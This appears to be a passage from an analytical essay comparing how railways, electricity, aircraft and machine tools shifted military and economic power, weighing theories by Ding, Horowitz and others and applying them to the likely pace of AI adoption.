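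That judgement is doubtful. It rests partly on what Japanese leaders told American interviewers after the surrender. By the Survey's own account, the six men on Japan's war council remained split three to three after Hiroshima and the Soviet attack, and the emperor had to decide. Submarines had also sunk much of the shipping that brought Japan its oil and food, and the country had entered the war with about a tenth of America's industrial capacity.

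### When aircraft became decisive

Aircraft helped armies from 1914, eleven years after the first flight, and by 1918 a large offensive without them would have been reckless. They were first decisive in a campaign in 1940, when German aircraft helped to break the French front and British fighters denied Germany the control of the air it needed for invasion. Both results also depended on other things: tanks and infantry at Sedan, and radar, telephones and the Channel in Britain.

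That was 37 years after Kitty Hawk, almost the same as the 36 years between the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway and Prussia's victory over Austria. Counting from the first scheduled airline, in 1914, shortens the lag to 26 years. Aviation clearly became useful to armies faster than railways did, but whether it also became decisive faster depends on the starting date.

Japan's attacks in December 1941 are an equally strong case. Its carrier aircraft crippled the American battleships at Pearl Harbor, and its land-based bombers sank two British capital ships off Malaya for the loss of four aircraft. With control of the air, Japan overran South-East Asia in a few months. Its lead lasted six months, until it lost four carriers at Midway in June 1942. It could not replace ships or pilots as fast as the United States could.

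The Allied lead of 1944–45 was different because neither Germany nor Japan could counter it before the war ended. Germany had a better aeroplane, the Me 262 jet fighter, and had built about 1,400 jets by May 1945. But it was short of fuel and experienced pilots, and Allied aircraft were attacking its airfields.

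## Comparisons between armed forces: who gained from new technology

Campaign histories cover one war at a time, so they seldom show why one country gained more from a technology than another that also had it. Some political scientists have looked for the reasons by comparing several states, or the same states over a long period. They disagree about whether a technology that spreads through civilian life helps weaker armed forces catch up.

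### Electricity in armies and navies

Ding and Dafoe studied how armed forces used electricity, mainly from the mid-nineteenth century to 1918. They argue that general-purpose technologies have broad effects in war, because these technologies improve many military activities rather than produce one war-winning weapon. They also argue that the effects are partly indirect, because more productive factories can make more weapons, and delayed, because armed forces first need new skills, equipment and organisation.

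Armed forces used electric searchlights to guard harbours against night attacks, electric circuits to fire guns, and telephones and radio to send orders. Electricity was also central to the dreadnought, a type of battleship named after a British ship of 1906. Range finders and electrical communications let officers direct a ship's heavy guns from one place and hit targets much further away. These uses were less dramatic than the electric weapons many people at the time expected. An American magazine predicted in 1911 that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores and make guns obsolete.

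Armed forces also jammed and intercepted each other's radio signals. Russia jammed Japanese naval signals in 1904. In the First World War, Britain tracked German submarines by their radio traffic. It also broke German diplomatic codes, which let it read the Zimmermann telegram, Germany's proposal of an alliance with Mexico against the United States.

The evidence for the indirect effect is thinner. During the First World War, the US government restricted civilian use of electricity in industrial centres so that weapons factories would have enough. For the Second World War, Ding and Dafoe cite the more than 250,000 aircraft that American factories built, but those factories also had more workers and materials than their rivals. They also cite Michael Beckley's study of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, which found that countries with more productive economies fought more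 effectively. This supports a link between productivity and fighting power but does not isolate the effect of electricity.

They also write, wrongly, that electricity was among the highest priorities of Allied bombing because so much German industry depended on it. Griffith, an American air force officer who studied attacks on power systems in 1994, found that this was true only of early American plans. In August 1941 planners ranked electric power second only to defeating the German air force. A year later they ranked it fourth, and in 1943 a committee of analysts put it thirteenth. The Strategic Bombing Survey reported that, apart from isolated raids, the Allies never made the German power system a target.

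The planners had come to prefer targets that would weaken the German army before an invasion, and they overestimated how easily Germany could switch current between regions. Hansell's *The German Electric Power Complex as a Target System* puts the limit on exchange between neighbouring districts at only about 10 percent of the larger district's capacity. Hansell had helped write the 1941 plan and had some interest in defending it, but that figure came from the official who ran the German grid. German industry may therefore have depended on electricity as heavily as Ding and Dafoe suggest, but the bombing campaign hardly tested this.

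The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Even the first countries to adopt the main electrical innovations did not make them standard until just before the First World War, and others took until the 1920s or later.

The length of the delay depends on what counts as electricity. Ding and Dafoe count from the dynamo of 1866, but Russian electric mines had damaged two British ships in the Crimean War about ten years earlier, and both sides in the American Civil War used the telegraph. Armed forces used radio in war less than ten years after Guglielmo Marconi's first experiments in the mid-1890s. Single uses of electricity could help armed forces within a decade or so, but electricity took much longer to spread through a whole army or navy.

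### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Armed forces that use electricity for many purposes need many electricians and suppliers, most of whom work in civilian industry. According to Ding and Dafoe, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month shortly before 1914, when civilians with similar skills could earn about $100. The army had also preferred direct current for its coastal forts, but it eventually followed the power companies to alternating current because running separate systems had become too expensive.

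Ding and Dafoe therefore expect a general-purpose technology to favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. To test this, they compare Britain with Russia. Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. The Russian military had tried to make up for this by paying for research, training scientists and subsidising companies. Its mine specialists were good enough for Japan to send a delegation to learn from them in 1877. But Russia bought high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments abroad, and its own industry could not replace them when the war cut off imports.

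In August 1914, Germany defeated a Russian army at Tannenberg, in East Prussia, and captured about 100,000 men. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians sent orders by radio without proper encryption, so the Germans knew where the Russian forces were marching. The Russians also lost because their two armies were too far apart to help each other, and because the Germans used the railways to move a corps from one front to the other.

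Russia was also poorer than Britain, so it might have fallen behind in any new technology. Ding and Dafoe test this explanation with submarines, which reached navies in the same period and also changed naval warfare, but had hardly any civilian uses. If Russia's relative poverty explains its weakness in electrical technology, it should have lagged just as far behind in submarines.

Russia's submarines did fairly well. Before the war it had 18 with diesel-electric engines, some as good as the best foreign ones, and in 1912 it launched the world's first submarine minelayer. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarine sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 there in total. In the Black Sea, Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships.

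These figures make the two navies look more equal than they were. Britain had about 70 submarines in 1914 and sent only a few to the Baltic. The control also depends partly on electricity. Ding and Dafoe concede in a footnote that Russia relied on Germany for diesel-electric engines, and that this was one of the main weaknesses of its submarines.

The difference in scale is a bigger problem. A few dozen submarines need perhaps a thousand trained men, whereas an army of millions needs telephones and operators everywhere. Russia's record with aircraft suggests that scale may matter more than generality. Russia may have started the war with more aircraft than anyone else, but it then built far fewer than Britain, France or Germany. Ding and Dafoe do not count aircraft as a general-purpose technology, yet Russia fell behind in them as badly as in electricity. A weak industrial base may hurt a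 country whenever it needs large numbers of anything complicated.

The result also depends on which countries are compared. Germany had a larger electrical industry than Britain in 1914, but Britain won the contest in radio intelligence. The United States also had a strong electrical industry, yet its navy resisted radio for years. An army or navy probably needed a strong civilian electrical industry to make full use of electricity, but these cases suggest that this was not enough.

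The evidence that British forces depended on civilian electricians is also weaker than it looks. It includes the files of more than 8,000 men in Middlesex who appealed against conscription between 1916 and 1918. Among those who said their civilian work mattered more to the country than military service, far more worked in electrical jobs than in steel, chemicals or submarines. But few people in Middlesex, on the edge of London, made steel or submarines.

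### Railways and the size of armies

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, and concluded that railways did more than the French Revolution to create armies of millions. They reason that an army without railways had to carry its supplies by wagon or take food from the surrounding land, so a force of several million would soon have starved.

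A 2013 draft by Onorato and colleagues gives these averages for countries at war:

| Century | Average size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2.8 million | 3.4% |

They first looked for sudden changes in the size of armed forces after certain dates, using 443 country-years of war and comparing each country only with itself. They found no significant change after 1789, when the French Revolution began. After 1859, when France took its army to Italy by train, the average force was about 2 million larger, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. Both figures fell after 1970, when accurate long-range missiles became practical.

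Comparing armies before and after 1859 tests the effect of railways only indirectly, because much else changed after that date. Adding the length of each country's railways to the calculation gives a more direct test. Every additional 1,000 km of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after allowing for population, income, literacy and democracy. By the first estimate, the 42,000 km that Germany added between 1870 and 1910 would correspond to about 1.8 million more soldiers.

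Railway track length accounts for most of the increase in army size after 1859, but for less than half of the increase in the share of the population under arms. When the calculation includes track length, the increase in army size shrinks from 2 million soldiers to about 220,000 and is no longer statistically significant. The increase in the share under arms shrinks only from 2.1 to 1.2 percentage points and remains significant.

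Governments that wanted large armies might also have built more railways, which would make the effect of railways on army size look larger than it was. Onorato and colleagues reply that governments expecting war usually took control of railways and influenced their routes, but seldom built more of them. France's Freycinet Plan, which was partly military, may be an exception. The result still holds when they exclude Germany and Russia, where this problem is likely to be worst. In a wider sample of 60 countries since 1816, the estimate is much smaller, at 7,000 to 11,000 troops per 1,000 km of track.

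They also compared Britain's army with its navy, since ships do not need railways. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew to a little over two and a half times its 1813 size, and the army to more than thirteen times. The difference fits their argument, though Britain also needed far more soldiers in 1917 because it was fighting a huge land war in France.

Nationalism may also have contributed to the growth of armies. France's forces reached about 800,000 in 1812, roughly 2.2 times their peak in the 1740s, and by 1918 they were 6.6 times the 1812 figure. Onorato and colleagues used literacy as a rough measure of national feeling, because governments taught loyalty in schools. Literacy had no clear effect by itself, but it was associated with larger forces in countries with many railways. Patriotism may have made people willing to serve in the larger armies that railways made it possible to feed.

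The study measures the size of armies, which is weak evidence of who won. If two rivals can each field a million more men, neither has gained an advantage. A count of track also leaves out the organisation that gave Prussia its advantage in 1866 and 1870.

### Money, organisation and the aircraft carrier

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory, which addresses who can make use of such changes, in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argues that how fast a new way of fighting spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) includes his summary of the theory.

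Cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. When a new method is expensive but familiar, rich countries tend to keep their advantage. Reorganisation is hardest when the new method changes what an armed force regards as its main job, or threatens its highest-status officers. A leading power can then fall behind even though it can afford the equipment.

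Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but the British were the best in the world at using battleships, and their admirals had made their careers in them. These admirals saw carrier aircraft mainly as a way to spot targets for battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and came to use carriers as floating airfields that could attack on their own. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor showed how effective this could be, 23 years after the British invention.

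This contrast is slightly overstated. In November 1940, a year before Pearl Harbor, 21 old British biplanes flew from a carrier to the Italian port of Taranto and disabled three battleships. Britain's naval aviation had also suffered because the RAF controlled it for most of the interwar period. RAF control is still an organisational explanation, but it puts less of the blame on admirals who favoured battleships.

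Aircraft carriers remained hard to adopt even after everyone knew how to use them, because a navy has to launch and recover aircraft at sea while coordinating them with many other ships. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, according to Horowitz, who wrote in 2018 that China was only beginning to become competent after twenty years of work. China commissioned its third carrier in November 2025. Few countries have both the money and the patience to develop carriers, so they have tended to benefit states that were already strong.

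The theory also fits Prussia's use of railways. Horowitz notes that European countries all gained access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them effectively. Other armies then reorganised in the same way. No country could keep railways from the others, because companies were building them everywhere to carry freight.

Organisational capacity is difficult to measure before an armed force has tried to adopt a new technology. If a researcher concludes that a navy lacked the capacity for carriers only because it failed with them, the theory explains nothing. Horowitz suggests signs that an observer could check in advance, such as how much an armed force spends on research, how old it is, and how broadly it defines its job. These are reasonable but rough guides. For example, Britain had the oldest air force in the world in 1940, yet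 it used radar better than anyone else.

### Why advanced weapons have become harder to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. They disagree with the common view that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what others have spent years inventing. A country that steals the design of a jet engine, for example, still needs people and factories able to build a reliable one.

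Gilli and Gilli compare two rivalries. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany quickly built battleships comparable to the British Dreadnought. A century later, they found, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, which are hard to detect by radar. Dreadnought entered service in December 1906 and the first German equivalent in October 1909, less than three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, and the J-20 was not clearly its equal.

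Aircraft of the First World War were much simpler than either, and Fokker took only about six months to answer the Sopwith triplane. Three examples do not establish a trend, but they fit the argument that lead times have grown as weapons have become more complicated.

The political scientist Robert Farley largely agreed with them but thought they had left out laws and trade. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he pointed out that governments restrict arms exports because technical difficulty alone does not keep weapons from spreading. Intellectual property law probably also limits China's access to the industrial processes it needs. Countries can also buy advanced weapons from one another instead of copying them.

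In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis say that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, and that China lagged in both engines and aviation software. This is a good reason why stolen plans are not enough, but it does not show how much of China's delay came from the technology's complexity and how much from export controls.

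The two cases also differ in more than the complexity of the weapons. Imperial Germany had some of the world's best steel, engineering and electrical companies when it copied the Dreadnought, whereas China had a much weaker aviation industry when it began work on stealth fighters. China's slower imitation could therefore reflect the state of its industry as much as the weapon. China has since replaced the J-20's Russian engines with its own, which suggests that the barrier was high but could be overcome with time.

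Copying a weapon does not guarantee an advantage. Germany matched the design of the Dreadnought within three years, but Britain built more ships of that type and kept control of the North Sea. A rival may also counter a weapon without building an equivalent, for example by using better radar and missiles against a fighter aircraft.

### Whether civilian technologies narrow military gaps

Horowitz expects a technology to spread quickly between armed forces if civilian companies drive its development and the military versions are closely related to the civilian ones. The leader's advantage would then shrink. Daniel Drezner argued similarly in 2019 that general-purpose technologies have more of a levelling effect than prestige projects such as space programmes, which cost more to start and rely more on governments.

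Ding and Dafoe object that access to a technology is a poor measure of adoption. An army that buys one dynamo has not learned to use electricity for lighting, communications and gunnery. They expect general-purpose technologies to favour countries with a broad base of engineers and suppliers, which may not be those with the strongest armed forces. They would therefore expect a challenger with better civilian industry to gain ground.

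Horowitz also allows for exceptions. A civilian technology may not narrow the gap if its most advanced forms are very expensive, or if the versions that matter in war come from military research. The dispute is therefore mostly about which outcome is more common. The cases from railways, electricity and aviation divide roughly as follows:

| Case | What happened to the gap | Which view it supports |
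|---|---|---|
| Prussian and French railways, 1866–1914 | France caught up in about 20 years | Horowitz and Drezner |
| British, French and German fighters, 1915–17 | Each lead lasted six to nine months | Horowitz and Drezner |
| British and Russian military electricity, to 1918 | Russia stayed far behind | Ding and Dafoe |
| Russian aircraft production, 1914–18 | Russia fell far behind the main producers | Ding and Dafoe on industry, though they exclude aircraft |
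| Aircraft carriers, 1918–41 | The United States and Japan overtook Britain | Horowitz on organisation, but not on levelling |

The cases that support levelling are all contests between industrial countries. France could match Prussia's use of railways because it already had tracks, engineers and railway companies, and mainly needed to organise them better. Russia, by contrast, had no comparable electrical industry to organise. A technology can thus narrow the gap between leading powers while leaving less industrial countries further behind, which would give both sides of the debate evidence for their view.

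Japan fits this pattern less easily. It had industrialised late, yet in May 1905 a Japanese ship used radio to report the approach of a Russian fleet, and the Japanese navy destroyed most of that fleet at Tsushima. Perhaps a country with a small electrical industry could equip a few dozen warships with radio, but not an army of millions. That would also explain why Russia could field submarines in 1914 but could not build a modern communications network for its army.

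## Comparisons between great powers: which economies rose, and why

Armed forces depend on the economies that supply them, so political scientists also study how technology helps one great power overtake another in wealth. Their two main explanations differ over whether a country gains more from being first with a technology or from using it widely.

The older explanation is that countries rise through leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries such as cotton textiles in the late eighteenth century and electrical equipment in the late nineteenth. The political scientists Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson argued that one country tends to dominate such an industry in its early years. Its firms earn monopoly profits because they have few foreign competitors, and these profits, they argued, help the whole economy pull ahead of its rivals.

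The other explanation comes from Jeffrey Ding, who also co-wrote the study of electricity in armed forces. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), he argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through the most industries gains most, even if others invented it. The gain comes decades after the invention because each industry has to make complementary changes first. Ding published the argument as a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, in 2024.

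The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Leading sectors | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gain comes | Soon after the invention | Decades later |
| Where the advantage comes from | Being first and selling to the world | Using the technology widely at home |
| Which industries become more productive | A few new ones | Many, old and new |
| Whom a country needs to train | Leading scientists | Large numbers of ordinary engineers |

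### Which country overtook Britain

Britain lost its industrial lead between 1870 and 1914. Many accounts of this concentrate on Germany, partly because Anglo-German rivalry preceded the First World War. Ding's figures, with Britain as 100, suggest that they should pay more attention to the United States:

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Total output, 1871 | about 120 | about 75 |
| Total output, 1913 | about 340 | about 114 |
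| Output per worker, about 1871 | 90 | 60 |
| Output per worker, about 1891 | 94 | 61 |
| Output per worker, about 1911 | 118 | 76 |

Germany overtook Britain in total output but never came close in output per worker. Ding puts more weight on efficiency, so he thinks any explanation must mainly account for the American rise. This is awkward for leading-sector theory, whose supporters often cite German chemicals and electrical goods as their main example.

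### Electricity came too late

No country had a monopoly on electricity. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884, and their first electric trams between 1887 and 1896. Ding picks out 29 innovations in chemicals, electricity, motor vehicles and steel from a published list of major innovations between 1850 and 1914. German firms introduced nine of them, American and British firms six each, and French firms five. The other three came from several countries.

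The countries differed much more in how widely they used electricity. In 1900 the United States had ten times as many miles of electric tramway as Germany, which came second. By 1912 the United States generated about two and a half times as much electricity per person as Germany and five times as much as Britain. But Germany held about half of the world's electrical exports, so it should have gained the most from electricity if the gains depended on dominating foreign markets.

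Ding adds that foreign trade provided only 8 percent of American national income in 1913, compared with 26 percent in Britain. But firms can also earn monopoly profits at home, and American tariffs on industrial goods were very high. His evidence is therefore stronger against the idea that one country monopolised invention than against the idea that monopoly profits helped.

On Ding's own evidence, electricity came too late to explain America's rise before 1914, so it supports his argument less than it seems to. The United States passed Britain in output per worker in the 1890s or 1900s, when electric motors were only beginning to spread through American factories. Ding also cites a study by Sergio Petralia, which found that American counties with more electrical patents did not grow significantly faster before 1914.

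*From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), a book review, lists electrification among the causes of the American rise between 1870 and 1914. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) more accurately describes electrification as an example of slow diffusion.

The United States overtook Britain later in total factor productivity than in output per worker. It was still nearly 10 percent behind around 1910 and was nearly 10 percent ahead by 1919–20. In the same decade, electric motors became the main source of power in American factories. Electricity could therefore have contributed to the change, though the First World War also disrupted the British economy, and Ding warns that the figures for capital are unreliable.

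### Machine tools and interchangeable parts

Ding attributes the American rise mainly to machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal. A craftsman making a gun filed each piece until it fitted the next, so a part from one gun might not fit another. Under what became known as the American system of manufacture, each piece passed through a series of machines that each did a single operation. The parts came out nearly identical, so workers could assemble them with little or no filing.

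The turret lathe, which dates from 1845, and the universal milling machine, from 1861, had already had time to spread. By 1867 one manufacturer had sold the milling machine to 31 other toolmakers and to 27 firms whose products ranged from ammunition to jewellery. Makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars took up improved metal-cutting methods one after another between 1880 and 1910.

The United States used machine tools in more industries than Britain or Germany did, although British tools were better than American ones and Germany led in some types. In 1907 American industry used more than twice as much horsepower per hour worked as British or German industry. British engineers who toured American factories in the 1850s had already reported that Americans were using specialised machines in almost every branch of manufacturing.

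Ding also points out that productivity rose in many industries at once. Between 1899 and 1909 it grew steadily in nearly 60 percent of 80 sampled manufacturing industries. However, many unconnected improvements would produce the same pattern, and Bakker and colleagues interpret it that way.

Machine tools' contribution to national output is hard to estimate. The industry was tiny, with sales of about $31.5 million in 1914, so nearly all the benefit must have gone to its customers. Ding quotes the historian Joel Mokyr, who was certain that a social-saving calculation for interchangeable parts would show a large gain. Mokyr was predicting the result, whereas researchers have produced actual estimates for railways and electricity, though these disagree.

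Steel is the best case for a leading sector. American and German output both passed Britain's by the early 1890s, which matches the timing of Britain's decline. Ding replies that Britain had developed much of the new technology and had moved into better and more expensive steel, while Germany dumped cheap steel abroad. In 1890 Britain made about four times as much of the higher-quality open-hearth steel as Germany. He also notes that Britain exported more steel than either rival in 1922, but this is weak evidence because Germany had by then lost Lorraine and its steelworks.

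### The role of engineers

The United States trailed both Britain and Germany in science, but Ding argues that it made up for this by training many more ordinary engineers and mechanics. The country had fewer than half as many machinists as blacksmiths in 1870, but almost twice as many machinists as blacksmiths by 1910. The number of engineering schools rose from six in 1862, when Congress began granting land to support technical colleges, to 126 in 1917.

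Engineers with common training could adapt one industry's machines for another. Their professional societies also promoted standard sizes for parts such as screws, so that factories could use one another's equipment. Ding cites research by William Maloney and Felipe Valencia Caicedo, who found that American counties with more engineers in 1880 were more industrialised decades later. The engineers had a stronger effect on incomes than on patents, which suggests they did more to spread technology than to invent it.

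Much of the growth in engineering training came too late to explain the United States' rise, however. In 1906 the United States had about ten times as many engineering students as Britain, but it had already overtaken Britain in the 1890s. Engineers may also have moved to counties that were already likely to industrialise.

Americans may also have used more machines because skilled labour was scarce. Broadberry and Irwin (2004), in *Labor Productivity in the United States and the United Kingdom*, describe the United States as having plenty of land and raw materials but few skilled craftsmen, which made machines that saved skilled labour well worth buying. Britain had many craftsmen and fewer resources, so it made sense for British firms to keep producing customised goods. If this explanation is right, American engineering schools may have been partly a response to the spread of machinery.

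### Farms and services

The largest difficulty for both theories is that the United States was already far ahead of Britain in manufacturing productivity when this period began, so it did not overtake Britain during it. Broadberry and Irwin estimate that output per worker in American manufacturing was more than twice Britain's between 1840 and 1860, and nearly twice for the rest of the century. The United States took the overall lead in the 1890s, when its productivity in services improved and a smaller share of Americans worked on farms.

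When workers leave farming for other jobs, average output can rise even if neither kind of work becomes more productive. Suppose a farm worker produces $200 of goods a year, any other worker produces $500, and half the workforce farms. The average is $350. If farming's share of the workforce falls to 30 percent, the average rises 17 percent, to $410.

Broadberry argues in *Market Services and the Productivity Race, 1850–2000* that firms made services more productive by "industrialising" them, which meant handling large volumes at low profit margins. Sears worked in much the same way.

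Machine tools may still have played a part. They could explain why American industry was so productive to begin with, and therefore why people who left farms for factories produced so much more. They also helped manufacturers build better harvesting machines, so farms needed fewer workers. But this is a different argument from the claim that the spread of machine tools after 1870 caused American industry to overtake its rivals.

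The same figures weaken the case against leading sectors. Broadberry (2001), in *Openness And Britain's Productivity Performance, 1870-1990*, finds that German industry had caught up with British industry before 1914. Germany remained behind overall because more of its people worked on farms and its services were less productive. Its chemical and electrical companies could therefore have done a lot for German industry even though the economy as a whole did not overtake Britain's.

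The date when the United States took the lead is also uncertain. In *Changing economic leadership*, Frankema, Woltjer and Smits compared productivity by sector around 1910 and concluded that this happened earlier than the widely used Maddison figures suggest. Ding relies partly on those figures. An earlier date would make electricity an even less likely cause and leave less time for the machine tools that spread after 1870 to have produced the lead.

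### The 2025 roundtable

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), published in *Asia Policy* in October, collects four reviews of Ding's book and his reply. Daniel Drezner had earlier written that great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". In the collection, he accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to such sectors.

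Drezner's main complaint was that the book leaves out politics. A new technology creates winners and losers, and Ding says little about how governments choose between them. Drezner also thought the theory worked only in hindsight, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. And if one country starts to overtake another decades before the change becomes visible, few politicians will have reason to plan for it.

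Ding agreed that the politics needed more study. He suggested that policies to spread a technology may struggle for support because their benefits are scattered across many groups, while help for a single industry benefits a narrower group. In response to the objection about hindsight, he said that researchers can look for general-purpose technologies by counting how many different classes of patent mention each one. He also said that he saw his job as explaining what happened, and that it was up to politicians to act on it.

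Ding credits machine tools, an older technology than electricity, with the gains before 1914. A government in 1880 that wanted results within thirty years would have done better to encourage machine tools, but patent counts might well have pointed it to electricity, which was the right choice for the 1920s.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked which kinds of training work, since Ding seems to identify good institutions by their results. Ding conceded that he had not specified which kinds. He replied that the form had changed from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes to university degrees in computer science, but the purpose had always been to spread engineering knowledge widely. This does not fully answer the question. Between the world wars, Britain had more accredited chemical engineers per person than the United States, yet it spread chemical methods less widely. Ding blames weak links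 between British universities and industry. That explanation is plausible, but it implies that the number of engineers is not a sufficient test of good institutions.

Wei and Solingen also wanted more discussion of relations between countries, such as dependence on foreign suppliers. They asked whether wars and political ambition might cause the spread of technologies rather than result from it.

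David Kang argued that total size matters most, and that Japan was never likely to catch the United States because it had far fewer people. Ding replied that power depends on both size and efficiency. Their disagreement also affects how to judge the earlier period, because by size alone the United States was already ahead of Britain in 1871 and Germany did overtake Britain before 1914.

The historian Victor Seow asked who decides that a technology has spread successfully. National figures can hide large differences in how people use and maintain it, as the Taftville mill showed.

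### Few cases and a missing railway

Ding has only three historical cases: Britain's industrial revolution, the American rise, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. The book adds a statistical comparison of more countries, but only for computing. In a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels research centre, he said he was trying to explain only how technology contributed to Britain's rise if it was the main cause. That limit is reasonable, but with three cases it is difficult to separate the effects of technology from those of immigration, natural resources and other factors.

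Japan is Ding's best evidence against the leading-sector explanation. Its firms dominated important parts of consumer electronics and semiconductors, but growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.4 percent a year in 1983–91 to 0.2 percent in the 1990s, and Japan never overtook the United States. Ding points out that American businesses made wider use of computers. He admits that the case gives his own theory only modest support, since a country can fail to overtake another for many reasons. Kang blames Japan's reluctance to reform its economy.

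The results also depend on which technologies count. In both of the earlier cases, the most famous general-purpose technology arrived too late to explain the country's rise, and Ding credits iron machinery instead of steam in Britain and machine tools instead of electricity in the United States. He had reason to expect this because the older technologies had been spreading for longer. But a researcher with four candidates is fairly likely to find one that fits the dates. Some economists also consider machine tools only nearly general-purpose because manufacturers were their main users. Supporters of leading sectors can also choose a technology that fits, such as steel.

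Ding leaves railways out of the American case because Fogel and Fishlow found that they contributed only modestly to growth. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's much larger estimates make that omission harder to justify. Railways also joined distant towns into a national market, and a factory needs a large market to make it worth buying a separate machine for every operation. Sears needed a large market too, so railways may have helped both to spread machine tools and to raise service productivity. Railways alone cannot explain why the United States pulled ahead, because Britain and Germany had more track for their area, but neither country had such a large home market for railways to connect.

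## What the precedents say about the speed of an AI race

People debating AI draw at least four conclusions from these histories. Some expect AI to take decades to change economies and armies, as electricity did. Jeffrey Ding concludes that the country that adopts AI most widely will gain more than the country that invents the most. Michael Horowitz's theory implies that AI will spread quickly among armed forces and narrow the gaps between them. Others argue that a lead of a few months could become a decisive advantage, although most of the precedents suggest otherwise.

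AI could reach every army within a few years and still take decades to change how any of them fights.

### Electricity as a forecast for AI

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world profoundly but slowly because, as their later essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains, AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it rather than when a laboratory develops it.

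*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan hosted by the World Bank, divides the path from invention to effect into four stages and illustrates them with language models. The model comes first, then a product built on it, such as a code editor, then early users who make simple apps, and finally a society that has adapted its habits and institutions. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to speed up the later stages. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the consequences of the delay.

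The factory histories support much of this forecast, since factories got the full benefit of electric motors only after owners had changed their buildings, machines and management. But the forecast also assumes that firms will need about as long to reorganise around AI as they did around motors, and that AI itself cannot shorten the work. The factory histories cannot establish either assumption.

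Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they predict slow effects even if AI keeps improving fast. This is consistent, but it means that test scores cannot count against their view and only figures on AI's use and benefits can.

An estimate of "decades" also requires a starting date. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simple neural network in 1958, neural networks took over image recognition after 2012, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Adding electricity's lag of about 40 years to these dates gives 1998, 2052 and 2062. The last date is probably the fairest application of the analogy, because ChatGPT, like Pearl Street, was a commercial service that the public could buy. Someone who dates AI from the 1950s could reasonably say that the decades have already passed.

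Ding and Dafoe expect AI's effects on armed forces to be broad but delayed, as electricity's were. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their original essay, so citing them on an arms race goes beyond what they argued.

### What the 2026 figures measure

Census Bureau figures show that 25.0 percent of American establishments use AI and 28.2 percent expect to use it within six months (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The share is above 60 percent in computing and publishing, while growth in adoption has slowed among firms with fewer than ten employees. The bureau began asking about AI use in any business function in November 2025, so earlier figures are not comparable.

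Electric motors took 26 years from their first factory use to supply a quarter of factory power, whereas a quarter of businesses were using AI four years after ChatGPT's release. The comparison makes AI's spread look faster than it is, because horsepower measures how much work motors could do, while a firm counts as an AI user even if it only drafts letters with a chatbot. As at the Taftville mill, where new motors turned the old shafts, a firm can adopt a technology without reorganizing its work around it.

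Figures for individual workers show the same gap between trying a technology and relying on it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. However, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

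Profits have changed less. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists who briefed Kevin Warsh, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, described AI use as "wide but shallow" and said that firms, not the technology, set the pace of adoption.

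AI's productivity gains so far are concentrated. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is climbing fast in a few AI-heavy American industries while their payrolls shrink. In the 1920s, by contrast, productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. If AI is following the same path as electricity, it has not yet reached the stage of widespread gains.

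Lichtenberg thinks AI so far looks more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1 percent of GDP. British railways looked much the same before 1850, when nearly all their measured contribution to growth came from investment in track and trains.

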